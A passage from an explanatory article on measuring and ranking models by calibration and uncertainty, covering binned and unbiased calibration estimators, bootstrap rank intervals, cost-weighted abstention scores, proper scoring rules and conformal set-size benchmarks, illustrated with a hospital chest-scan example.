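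Putting all 1,000 answers in one bin would give the correct ranking here, but wide bins can understate calibration error. If a model is overconfident at 90% confidence and underconfident at 60%, the two errors can cancel in a bin that contains both.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, derive the upward bias for the squared gap in a bin:

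bias = variance of (outcome − confidence) / n,

with outcomes of 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. More accurate models have less variable outcomes and so less bias. The bias also falls if the model is more confident on the answers it gets right, so two merits other than calibration improve the calibration score.

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers. Within one family of models, after they rescaled each model's confidences with a single fitted number, ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE. Changing the number of bins changed the ranking by ECE but rarely changed the set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE, so they recommend considering accuracy and ECE together.

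The bias in ECE can't be measured directly on real data because the true calibration error is unknown. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) therefore used simulated answers. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, drew answers from those curves, and compared the average ECE with the error that the curves implied. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. In a separate simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 answers, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

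The bias also led to bad choices. Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose one of three methods for correcting the confidences of each of ten classifiers, and they chose the best method for only three classifiers. With a variant of ECE that uses as many equal-sized bins as possible while accuracy still rises with confidence, they chose the best method for seven.

More data would remove this bias, but accuracy would still affect ECE. If a model reports confidence q on every answer and is right a smaller fraction a of the time, its true calibration error is q − a, which falls as accuracy rises. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) controlled for accuracy in several ways, including comparing two language models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. With accuracy controlled, the model that originally scored better no longer did in 265 of 720 comparisons.

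That is good evidence that accuracy drives many calibration rankings, but it does not prove that the original 265 orders were wrong, because selecting questions by outcome distorts measured calibration. If we take the answers that a perfectly calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, and keep only those where it and a stronger model were both right or both wrong, the weaker model will usually be right on well over 70% of them and will look underconfident.

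### rankECE and V-ECE

Two estimators from 2026 avoid the upward bias without bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, start from the residual of each answer, which is its outcome minus its confidence. Squaring a residual would mix miscalibration with luck, because even a perfectly calibrated 70% produces residuals of 0.3 and −0.7. They instead sort the answers by confidence and multiply the residuals of neighbours:

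rankECE = (1/n) Σ (residual of answer i) × (residual of answer i + 1).

Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so they share any miscalibration at that level. The random variation in their outcomes is independent and averages out. For the ten chest scans in the first section, the nine products add up to −0.59, which gives a rankECE of −0.059. The true quantity is a squared error and cannot be negative, so the negative estimate means the ten scans show no sign of miscalibration. Their ECE with five bins was 0.115.

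On average, rankECE does not exceed the true squared calibration error, while the usual binned estimate can exceed it by an amount that grows with the number of bins divided by n. But rankECE can be too low if the difference between accuracy and confidence rises and falls many times as confidence increases, because neighbouring answers then no longer share the same miscalibration. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that these swings are limited, and Chatterjee and Barber explain that every estimator needs some assumption of this kind. The basic version also assumes that no two answers have the same confidence, so models that state round percentages need the extended version.

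An estimator without upward bias can still be very noisy. For a perfectly calibrated model with 1,000 answers near 70% confidence, rankECE has a standard deviation of about 0.007. That is roughly the true squared calibration error of a model whose confidence is always off by eight percentage points.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, treat the estimate as a prediction problem. For the absolute calibration error of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an answer is right, their procedure amounts to this:

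1. Split the answers into five parts.
2. Use four parts to train a recalibrator, a small model that predicts the chance of a right answer from the reported confidence.
3. On the fifth part, record outcome minus confidence wherever the recalibrator would raise the confidence, and confidence minus outcome wherever it would lower it.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average.

The expected average equals the true calibration error if the recalibrator always chooses the right direction, and is lower if it sometimes chooses the wrong one. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected average is zero whatever the recalibrator does. Ordinary ECE in effect chooses the direction for each bin after the outcomes are known, so it counts every chance deviation as miscalibration.

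V-ECE assumes that the fifth part is independent of the other four, so a hospital with several scans per patient would have to keep each patient's scans in the same part. It also needs a recalibrator good enough to find the miscalibration, or the estimate will be too low. Berta and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, which reintroduces a small upward bias when the true error is small.

One study tested V-ECE on 176 yes-or-no classifiers of tabular data, using simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that use the same answers for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in at least two thirds of the trials. The versions of V-ECE overestimated it in no more than about a third, and the default version typically recovered 84% of the true absolute error.

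With two classes, however, when Berta and colleagues ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by absolute calibration error, the best upward-biased estimator had a rank correlation with the true order about 0.1 higher than V-ECE's. An overestimate that all eight share does not change their order. Someone who only wants to choose among such classifiers may do better with the biased estimator, as long as they do not quote its value as the calibration error. With more than two classes, V-ECE gave the best ranking as well.

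### Repeated answers and new questions

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so evaluators can enlarge a sample by repeating questions or by adding new ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated questions. It distinguishes response calibration, which compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which compares confidence with the chance μ that the model answers the question correctly on any one attempt. With k attempts, the estimate of μ has variance μ(1 − μ)/k. At μ = 0.5 and k = 100, the 95% margin of error is about ±10 percentage points.

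To find out how many answers per question were needed, one study collected 200 for each question and drew smaller sets from them, 1,000 times at each size. For most combinations of the three language models and seven text datasets, both the Brier scores and the ranking of scoring methods were stable by 100 answers per question, and often sooner. This check slightly overstates stability because each set of 100 contains half of the 200 answers it is compared with.

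The stable ranking also has a mathematical explanation. Noise in the estimate of μ adds the same amount, μ(1 − μ)/k, to every scoring method's expected squared error on that question, so the methods' expected order does not change. The amount differs between models with different values of μ, but at 100 attempts it is at most 0.0025.

Yang, Wu and colleagues kept the questions fixed in this check, so it cannot show whether the ranking would hold on other questions. The number of questions usually matters more, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, show with 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times per prompt. For N questions and R attempts at each,

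variance of average accuracy = (1/N) × (variance between questions + average variance within a question / R).

Adding questions shrinks both terms in the brackets, while adding attempts shrinks only the second. The models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so the second term was already small. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Models that answer with more randomness would gain more from repeated attempts.

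Zhou and colleagues also calculated that treating the 495 attempts as 495 separate problems makes the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. Similarly, an evaluation with 100 answers about each of 50 chest scans has 5,000 answers but covers only 50 scans.

### Bootstrap intervals for ranks

Evaluators can seldom afford a second test set to check a ranking. The paired bootstrap imitates one:

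1. From the N test questions, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the metric for every model on this same draw, and rank the models.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. For each pair of models, find the interval that holds the middle 95% of the differences in the metric, or in rank. If it includes zero, the data do not settle which model is better.

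Using the same draw for all models narrows the interval for the difference between them, because a scan that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. Suppose model A reads 150 of 200 scans correctly and model B reads 140. If A alone is right on 20 scans and B alone on 10, the paired 95% interval for A's lead of five percentage points runs from about −0.3 to 10.3. Separate draws for each model would give about −3.7 to 13.7. Both intervals include a tie, but the paired one comes much closer to excluding it. The evaluator has to recalculate AUROC in full on each draw because it is not an average over questions.

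Published rankings often look unreliable under this test. Zhou and colleagues resampled both the problems and the attempts, and could not tell which was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026) describes a competition to detect hallucinations in the output of vision-language models. Among the leading systems in English, the probability that one outranked the system just below it was only 0.32 to 0.45 over 25,000 bootstrap draws, whereas a stable ranking would give values near 1.

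*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) proposes that leaderboards show each model's probability of holding each rank, and sort models into tiers of those whose rank intervals share at least one position. It also adjusts scores for the winner's curse, because the model that comes first in a noisy comparison was probably somewhat lucky and is likely to score lower next time.

When each model's rank has its own 95% interval, confidence in the whole table can be lower than 95%. With 20 models, about one interval would miss the true rank on average. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore distinguishes intervals that are valid for one model at a time from those that are valid for all models at once. A hospital choosing from the whole table needs intervals that are valid for all models at once, but if it has already settled on one model, it can use that model's separate interval.

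Roelofs and colleagues point out that resampling can estimate variance but not bias, which is a systematic error of unknown size. In the example with 100 bins of ten, the bootstrap would rank the overconfident model above the 70% model in nearly every draw, and the narrow interval would make the wrong ranking look certain.

### How many error-free answers a safety claim needs

A sample can be large enough to rank models but too small to estimate their error rates precisely. Suppose four models each have 60 accepted answers, and one makes no errors while each of the others makes at least 12. The error-free model ranks first in practically every bootstrap draw. But the bootstrap interval for its error rate is zero to zero, because there are no errors to draw, even though a model with a true error rate of 4.8% would get through 60 answers without an error about one time in 20.

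If the true error rate is r, the chance of no errors in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or roughly 3/r.

For a limit of 1%, this gives 299 accepted answers, all correct. One error raises the requirement to 473, and two raise it to 628. For a limit of 0.1%, even an error-free test needs 2,995 accepted answers.

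The formula bounds the error rate only for the group that the answers come from. An error-free run on 299 scans from all patients does not bound the error rate for children or for scans from a portable machine, and each of those groups needs its own 299. If a group supplies 5% of the accepted answers and the hospital samples at random, the hospital must label about 6,000 accepted answers to get 299 from that group. A simple way to get joint 95% confidence in the limits for ten groups is to use 99.5% confidence for each, which requires 528 error-free answers per group.

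The answers must also be independent, so repeated answers about one scan do not count as new ones. The hospital must fix its confidence threshold before looking at these answers. If it raises the threshold until no errors remain, that choice guarantees the zero count, and the formula no longer gives a valid bound.

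## How the cost of errors changes which model ranks first

When a model can abstain, a test yields three numbers: the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. An evaluator can't rank models on these until someone decides how many right answers it takes to make up for a wrong one, and what an abstention costs. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, introduced a metric that makes the first choice explicit. Effective Reliability gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer, and averages over all cases:

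Φ_c = share right − c × share wrong.

The original version also gives partial credit when only a few human annotators gave the same answer as the model, and it applies the penalty only if none did.

### Two models that trade places

Suppose model A answers every chest scan and is right 90% of the time. Model B answers 60% of the scans and passes the rest to a radiologist. It is right on 59% of all scans and wrong on 1%. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and a scan passed to the radiologist scores 0, then model A averages 0.90 − 0.10c per scan and model B averages 0.59 − 0.01c.

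| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | A |
| 3.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 | Nearly a tie |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.49 | B |
| 100 | −9.10 | −0.41 | Neither |

The lines cross at c ≈ 3.4, where 0.31 = 0.09c. Above c = 59, model B's score is negative too, and the hospital would do better to send every scan to a radiologist.

If the two models had these shares on every dataset, Kendall's W would be 1 at both c = 1 and c = 10, even though the rankings would be reversed. A consistent ranking across datasets at one cost is therefore weak evidence of the ranking at another.

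The zero for abstaining treats the radiologist's time as free. If each abstention instead costs r, the ranking is the same as with free abstentions and an error cost of

c′ = (c − r) / (1 + r).

With r = 0.5, the models switch rank at c = 5.7 instead of 3.4, because the 40% of scans that model B passes on now count against it.

The example also holds each model's behaviour fixed. If model A reported useful confidences, the hospital could use them to make it abstain on some scans. When an answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − c(1 − q) on average. This is better than abstaining, which earns 0, if q > c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% at c = 1, 91% at c = 10 and 99% at c = 100. If abstaining carries a penalty r, the threshold becomes (c − r)/(1 + c), as Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive in *UtilityBench*. Whitehead and colleagues chose a new threshold for each c on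 separate validation questions, so their scores compare models after each has been adjusted to that c.

### How often real rankings change

Whitehead and colleagues tested four vision-language models on about 106,000 questions about photographs. When a trained component decided when each model should abstain, CLIP-ViL ranked first whether the penalty for a wrong answer, c, was 1, 10 or 100. VisualBERT scored higher than ViLBERT at c = 1 (53.2 to 51.8 points out of 100) but lower at c = 100 (4.8 to 5.4). This reversal could be chance. The published percentages imply that at c = 100 VisualBERT gave about 68 completely wrong answers and ViLBERT about 59, and counts of this size vary by about eight from sample to sample.

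Lei and colleagues varied the cost of refusing to answer an answerable question. They gave 20 current language models 15,000 text questions, half of which had no proper answer, and estimated a separate error cost for each question. The ranking barely changed while the refusal cost was between 0.5 and 4, but it changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 onwards. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answered 41% of the questions, ranked near the top when this cost was zero and fell as it increased, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which answered 67%, rose.

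The median error cost in that benchmark was about 2, so the ranking changed noticeably only when an unnecessary refusal cost about four times as much as a typical error. For a hospital, passing a scan to a radiologist usually costs less than a wrong reading, and the ranking was fairly stable in that range. But the benchmark's large share of unanswerable questions favours cautious models, so a hospital with few such requests could get a different ranking.

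Some comparisons have the same winner at every plausible value of c, the penalty for a wrong answer. *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods of selecting a model's output words, designed to preserve the effect of an instruction to abstain. On 512 questions from VizWiz, both methods had higher Effective Reliability than the standard method they modify, for all nine vision-language models tested and at c = 1, 10 and 100. For fixed answers, Effective Reliability is a straight line in c, and two straight lines cross at most once, so a method that leads at both c = 1 and c = 100 also leads at every value in between.

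Stating the penalty for an error in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for choosing a threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested prompts with penalties of various sizes. On two sets of very hard questions, the models' average score fell below zero as the penalty rose, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes similar results from other work, including one in which an instruction to abstain affected behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. A hospital should therefore choose a threshold and apply it to the confidence scores itself.

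### Proper scoring rules

A threshold calculated from error costs works only if the confidences are well calibrated. Proper scoring rules reward calibrated confidences. If the true chance of a right answer is q, reporting a confidence of p = q gives the best expected score under a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper. The answer is right with probability q, for a penalty of (1 − p)², and wrong with probability 1 − q, for a penalty of p². The expected penalty is

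q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest at p = q.

A simpler rule adds p for a right answer and subtracts p for a wrong one. Its expected value is

qp − (1 − q)p = p(2q − 1).

The scoring rule is improper because the expected score is linear in the reported confidence p. The best report is full confidence if the model's chance of being right, q, is above one half, and zero confidence if q is below it. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.12 if it reports 60% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

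*Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule under the name confidence-weighted accuracy. Its benchmark has 178,000 questions about images, half of them unanswerable, some because software erased the relevant object from the picture. A language-model judge gives each answer a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a version of P(true) gives the confidence p. An answer with positive credit scores that credit times p, and an answer with zero credit scores −p. Half credits do not make the rule proper, because the expected score is still linear in p.

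For the ten chest scans in the first section, confidence-weighted accuracy is 0.225. It would rise to 0.40 if the hospital rounded every confidence to 0 or 1, with 0.50 rounded down. But rounding would give scan 1, at 95%, and scan 8, at 55%, the same confidence, and the hospital needs to tell them apart if it wants to automate only the safest cases.

Chandu and colleagues wanted their metric, confidence-weighted accuracy, to rise with accuracy and fall as ECE rises. They checked this by testing variants of their own models on the questions about erased objects. The metric correlated positively with accuracy, and it correlated more negatively with ECE than accuracy alone did. However, this check can't detect when the confidences are useless. If every model reported 100% confidence on every answer, confidence-weighted accuracy would be 2 × accuracy − 1 and ECE would be 1 − accuracy. The metric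 would then have a perfect positive correlation with accuracy and a perfect negative correlation with ECE.

Chandu and colleagues also suggest using the metric as a training reward. That would make the flaw more serious, because training would push models towards full confidence in any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong.

### ECUAS

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, build proper scoring rules directly from the decision to accept or reject an answer. ECUAS stands for expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, and lower values are better. The construction has three steps:

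1. Let a right answer cost 0, a wrong one 1, and a rejection γ, somewhere between 0 and 1. In terms of Effective Reliability, γ = 1/(1 + c).
2. Accept an answer if its reported chance of being wrong, u = 1 − p, is at most γ. Otherwise reject it and pay γ.
3. Add up the resulting costs over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹.

The evaluator chooses n. For free-text questions with many possible answers, and n above zero, the result is

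cost of a right answer = uⁿ⁺¹,

cost of a wrong answer = uⁿ⁺¹ + ((n + 1)/n) × (1 − uⁿ).

At n = 1, this metric is the error rate plus the Brier score, so the ten scans would score 0.40 + 0.199 = 0.599. As n grows, the metric approaches the plain error rate, which ignores confidence. At n = 0, the penalty for an answer given with confidence p is 1 − p if it is right and 1 − p − ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases its penalty from 2.40 to 4.62 at n = 0, but only from 1.81 to 1.98 at n = 1. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer could have severe consequences.

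ECUAS with n = 0 and n = 1 differ in how they scale scores before averaging them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer 1 − τ and a wrong one −τ, where τ is the confidence threshold. This is Effective Reliability divided by 1 + c, so both scores rank models the same way at any single cost, but they differ when averaged over thresholds. ECUAS with n = 0 equals one minus the average of undivided Effective Reliability, in which an error at a 99% threshold cancels 99 right answers. With n = 1, the average uses the divided version, in which an error subtracts at most 1.

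*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives its metric by averaging over thresholds. The result equals one minus ECUAS with n = 0, so higher is better. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o was right more often than the smallest Mistral model tested but had a much lower BAS, because it was more overconfident when wrong.

One wrong answer with a reported confidence of 100% would lower a model's BAS to minus infinity. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) therefore caps confidence at 99.99%, so a single answer can score no lower than about −8.2. The cap is a further assumption about costs, and evaluators should report it, since a different cap could change the ranking of models that often report 100%.

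### What changes with n

Estienne and colleagues compared three sources of confidence on 455 trivia questions whose answers they had checked by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order reverses completely between n = 0 and n = 1:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| P(true) | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
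| Stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Token probabilities lead by a wide margin at n = 0. Stated confidence leads at n = 1, but only by the equivalent of about two confident errors in 455 questions, so a new sample might reverse that lead. AURC hardly separates the two because it depends only on the order of the confidence values, not their size.

The results at n = 0 are also sensitive to incorrect correctness labels. When a language model judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's trivia answers, token probabilities had a better ECUAS than stated confidence, 0.329 against 0.465. With human labels, stated confidence had the better score, 0.185 against 0.278. A judge that wrongly rejects a few very confident answers can change the result, so a hospital that uses n = 0 should first have a radiologist check the very confident answers that the judge rejected.

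Some reversals disappear after recalibration. On a set of small photographs, the image classifier ResNet-20 scored 0.237 at n = 0 and VGG19 scored 0.312, where lower is better and 1 is no better than guessing from class frequencies. VGG19 was more accurate but overconfident. After recalibration, VGG19 scored 0.180 and ResNet-20 scored 0.190. VGG19 already had the better AURC before recalibration. If the hospital plans to recalibrate the models on its own scans, it should compare them afterwards.

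### When nobody knows the costs

Defenders of metrics such as AURC can reply that evaluators often don't know what errors will cost. The same benchmark may serve a hospital, a photo-sorting app and a help desk, and even people within one hospital may disagree about the costs. AURC and AUGRC don't require evaluators to specify them. Estienne and colleagues partly agree, accepting that ECUAS may not be the right metric if users will set their threshold by trial on their own data and don't need confidences they can read as probabilities.

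An evaluator who doesn't know the cost of an error, c, can report Effective Reliability across a range of costs. For models A and B, a plot of the score against c would show that A is best below 3.4, B is best from 3.4 to 59, and neither is worth using above 59. A hospital that puts the cost between 5 and 20 can choose B without settling on an exact number. Someone sorting holiday photographs, who puts the cost below 3.4, can choose A.

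The curve needs confidence intervals because a few errors can decide the result when the cost per error is high. In a test of 1,000 scans, model B's 1% error rate would mean ten wrong answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The cost per error at which B stops being worth using could then be from about 30 to 120.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) draws a curve of this kind for methods of estimating confidence. It reports the area under the curve for the whole range of risk preferences and for each of three parts of that range. The separate areas are more useful to a hospital than the total, which includes preferences the hospital would never have. Any single area assumes some weighting of the costs, as the choice of n does in ECUAS.

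A curve over one cost c still treats all errors alike, though missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than missing an old rib fracture. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems can give the same answers, with the same accuracy and AURC, and still differ in value because one is more confident in the more serious errors. They estimated the costs by having language models pick, from each group of four questions, the ones with the most and least serious consequences. On 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgments. That may be good enough for a general benchmark, but a hospital should have its own clinicians set the costs, because people and models may disagree about the errors that matter most to it.

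## Benchmark studies that rank multimodal models by uncertainty

Metrics such as Effective Reliability require someone to set a penalty for errors. Several benchmark studies avoid this by ranking multimodal models on the average size of their conformal sets, with smaller sets ranking higher. The studies below do not report Kendall's W, so every value of W in this section was calculated from their published tables. The rank correlations were also calculated from those tables, unless the text credits them to a paper.

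### TRON

The basic conformal procedure needs a fixed list of options, which an open question about a video does not have. *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) proposed TRON, which builds the list by sampling answers from the model. TRON does not use token probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

1. For each labelled calibration question, sample answers until an acceptable one appears, and record how many samples it took.
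2. Choose a risk level α and find the number of samples that was enough for a share 1 − α of these questions. Draw that many answers to every new question.
3. Group the answers by meaning. The frequency of an answer is the share of samples in its group.
4. Choose a second risk level β and find the frequency threshold that keeps the acceptable answer for a share 1 − β of the calibration questions. Drop every answer below it.
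5. Remove duplicates and count the answers that remain.

If new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, the chance that the set contains no acceptable answer is at most α + β − αβ. When α and β are both 0.1, this upper bound is 0.19.

Suppose a model is given a concert video and identifies the instrument as a violin three times, a cello once and a viola once. With a frequency threshold of 0.3, only the three violin answers remain. The last step removes duplicates, so the set size is one, as it would be if all five answers had been "violin". Without that step, the sizes would be three and five, and the model would look most uncertain when all its answers agreed.

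Wang and colleagues tested eight models on four sets of questions about videos, two multiple-choice and two open-ended. They propose comparing models by average set size after removing duplicates, partly because this metric is more stable across risk levels. To support this, they compared four open models on Video-MME, a multiple-choice dataset, holding α at 0.1 and varying β. As the risk level changed, the raw set sizes gave an ambiguous comparison of the models, while the sizes without duplicates still distinguished them.

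This is a good reason to remove duplicates, but it is weak evidence that the ranking is stable in general, because only the threshold changes while the questions and models stay the same. A set built with a higher frequency threshold lies inside the set built with a lower one, so results at neighbouring risk levels are bound to be similar. The order did change when Wang and colleagues replaced frequency with a score that also counts similar answers in the sample. PandaGPT-7B's average set size on Video-MME fell from 2.70 to 2.42, which moved it ahead of VideoLLaMA-13B, whose average fell from 2.58 to 2.52.

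The consistency of the eight models' rankings by average set size across the four datasets, measured by Kendall's W, is about 0.71. Random rankings would give 0.25 on average. But three closed models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, were much stronger than the others and nearly always had the smallest sets.

| Models compared | W for average set size | W for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
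| All eight | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| The five open models | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Among the five open models, set size gives a W slightly below the chance value. If the closed models always ranked first and the order within each group were random, W over all eight would still average 0.79. The agreement therefore comes from the gap between strong and weak models, which accuracy also shows. This agreement would not help a hospital choose between two models of similar strength.

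Results on MSVD, a set of open-ended questions about short clips, show how odd the metric can be for individual models.

| Open model | Accuracy on MSVD | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT-13B | 86.04% | 2.21 |
| NExT-GPT | 84.37% | 1.70 |
| VideoLLaMA-13B | 78.91% | 1.63 |
| VideoLLaMA-7B | 78.29% | 1.63 |
| PandaGPT-7B | 77.29% | 1.12 |

More accurate models tended to have larger prediction sets. PandaGPT-7B had the lowest accuracy of the eight models but the third-smallest sets, while PandaGPT-13B had the largest. Wang and colleagues cite such mismatches as a reason to report uncertainty alongside accuracy.

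Large sets could also come from the procedure. PandaGPT-13B's most frequent answer was right 86% of the time, so it could have met the 81% target by giving one answer per question. Its sets may be large because TRON draws few samples from a model that usually gives a correct answer early. With two samples, an answer's frequency can only be 50% or 100%, so a small change in the threshold can double the size of many sets.

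### Set size and calibration error give different rankings

Earlier in 2024, *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Kostumov, Nutfullin et al., 2024) introduced average set size as a way to compare vision-language models. The study used five multiple-choice datasets and also calculated ECE. Its main table covers ten models with language components of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, and some of these models ranked very differently on the two metrics.

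| Model | Rank by accuracy | Rank by set size | Rank by ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Monkey-Chat | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between set size and expected calibration error (ECE) is −0.18. Yet each metric ranks the models fairly consistently across the five datasets. Kendall's W is 0.56 for set size and 0.43 for ECE, compared with 0.20 expected by chance.

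Kostumov and colleagues conclude that expected calibration error (ECE) is unsuitable for estimating uncertainty, because it has no formal guarantee and doesn't correlate with their other results. But the lack of correlation could equally be evidence against prediction set size, and the guarantee holds for good and bad models alike, so it doesn't show which metric is better. Both metrics can be valid for Qwen-VL-Chat. It was the least accurate model and needed the largest prediction sets, but its confidences were closest to its actual accuracy.

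### Does set size add anything to accuracy?

Azad and colleagues applied the metric to newer models and harder questions. They used six multiple-choice datasets, ranging from school science diagrams to medical images, and aimed for 90% set coverage. InternVL3 8B had the highest average accuracy (56.8%) and the smallest sets (3.7 options on average). LLaVA 1.5 7B had the lowest accuracy (32.4%) and the largest sets (4.9 options). From this pattern, they conclude that models with more knowledge also estimate their own uncertainty better.

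Rankings by accuracy and by set size have a correlation of 0.93 across the 16 models in the main tables, so ranking by set size adds little to ranking by accuracy. The conformal procedure makes a close link likely because it sets its probability threshold using labelled questions. If a model often assigns a low probability to the right option, the threshold has to be low, and more options enter each set.

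Set size adds some information where its ranking differs from the accuracy ranking. Qwen 2.5 VL 3B was seven percentage points less accurate than Gemma 3 12B but had slightly smaller sets, 4.3 options against 4.4. This can happen if the right option tends to be a close second when the model is wrong. That would be useful to a radiologist who wants a shortlist of diagnoses, but it doesn't help a hospital decide which answers to check.

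To see why, suppose two models each choose among four diagnoses and are right on 80% of chest scans.

- Model M gives its four options probabilities of 60%, 30%, 7% and 3% on every scan. The right option comes first on 80% of scans, second on 15% and third on 5%.
- Model N gives its first choice 97% on two thirds of the scans and is always right on these. On the remaining third it gives 40% to its first choice and 20% to each of the others, and its first choice is right 40% of the time.

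At a target of 90%, the conformal procedure with model M returns two options for every scan. With model N, it returns one option for the easy scans and all four for the hard ones.

| | Accuracy | Average set size | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 80% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Model N | 80% | 2.0 | 0.92 |

The hospital can accept two thirds of model N's answers without accepting any errors, but no threshold separates model M's right answers from its wrong ones. Both models have the same average set size, so that metric cannot reveal this difference. Azad and colleagues do not report a measure of discrimination that could reveal such differences among their 16 models.

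Their claim that larger models do better has more support, since it holds for most comparisons within a family, but not all. LLaVA 1.5 13B had larger sets than the 7B version on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, and Gemma 3 12B had larger sets than the 4B version on visual mathematics. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* tested models on anomalous and ambiguous images and found that newer and larger models did better, but still tended to follow instructions so strictly that they hallucinated.

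Set sizes are comparable only if the sets have similar coverage. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that look up documents, reports coverage next to set size because a model can get smaller sets by leaving out right answers. On the visual mathematics questions in the study by Azad and colleagues, Molmo 7B D had slightly smaller sets than Gemma 3 27B (4.5 against 4.6), but its sets contained the right answer less often (85.9% against 92.6% of the time). It's unclear which model would have had smaller sets at equal coverage.

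The choice of scoring function creates a similar problem. Azad and colleagues average set sizes over three functions whose coverage can differ, so the average doesn't correspond to a single level of risk. For InternVL3 2B on ScienceQA, the score used in the basic procedure gave sets averaging 1.1 options with 90.9% coverage. Adaptive prediction sets, which scores each option by adding up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as it, gave sets averaging 3.0 options with 99.9% coverage.

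Set size will also become less informative as models improve. A model with accuracy above 90% can reach 90% coverage with one option per question, as InternVL3 8B did on ScienceQA under the basic score. All models above that accuracy would then have sets of about one option, and evaluators would need a stricter coverage target to tell them apart.

### Errors in the published figures

Azad and colleagues define their third scoring function, a margin score, as the probability of the model's first choice minus the probability of its second. This formula doesn't depend on which option is being scored, so all options for a question get the same value, and the prediction set must contain either all of them or none. To reach 92% coverage on five-option questions, such sets would need an average size of about 4.6.

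The reported margin-score sets for InternVL3 8B on ScienceQA have an average size of 1.0 and a coverage of 92.0%, which the printed formula cannot have produced. The researchers probably used a more sensible formula and misprinted it, but the paper does not show which one they used. The margin score supplies a third of every average set size.

The study's count of 18 models also needs qualifying, because two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, do not expose token probabilities. Azad and colleagues instead had these two write out a likelihood for each option. They tested this substitute on GPT-4o mini, whose token probabilities are available. Its written likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.29 with its real probabilities, and only 0.04 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU.

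In the resulting tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini each have the same accuracy, set sizes and coverage on all six datasets, to two decimal places. In the main table, however, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranges from 24.4% to 71.5%. The rows with repeated values are almost certainly mistaken, but the ranking of the other 16 models does not depend on them.

### The most consistent metric favours overconfident models

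Azad and colleagues also rank the models by the average entropy of their option probabilities, and describe lower values as better uncertainty quantification. They say the results mirror those for set size, but the rank correlation between the two is only 0.46.

| Metric | W over six datasets | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 1 |
| Average set size | 0.72 | 0.93 |
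| Average entropy | 0.95 | 0.61 |

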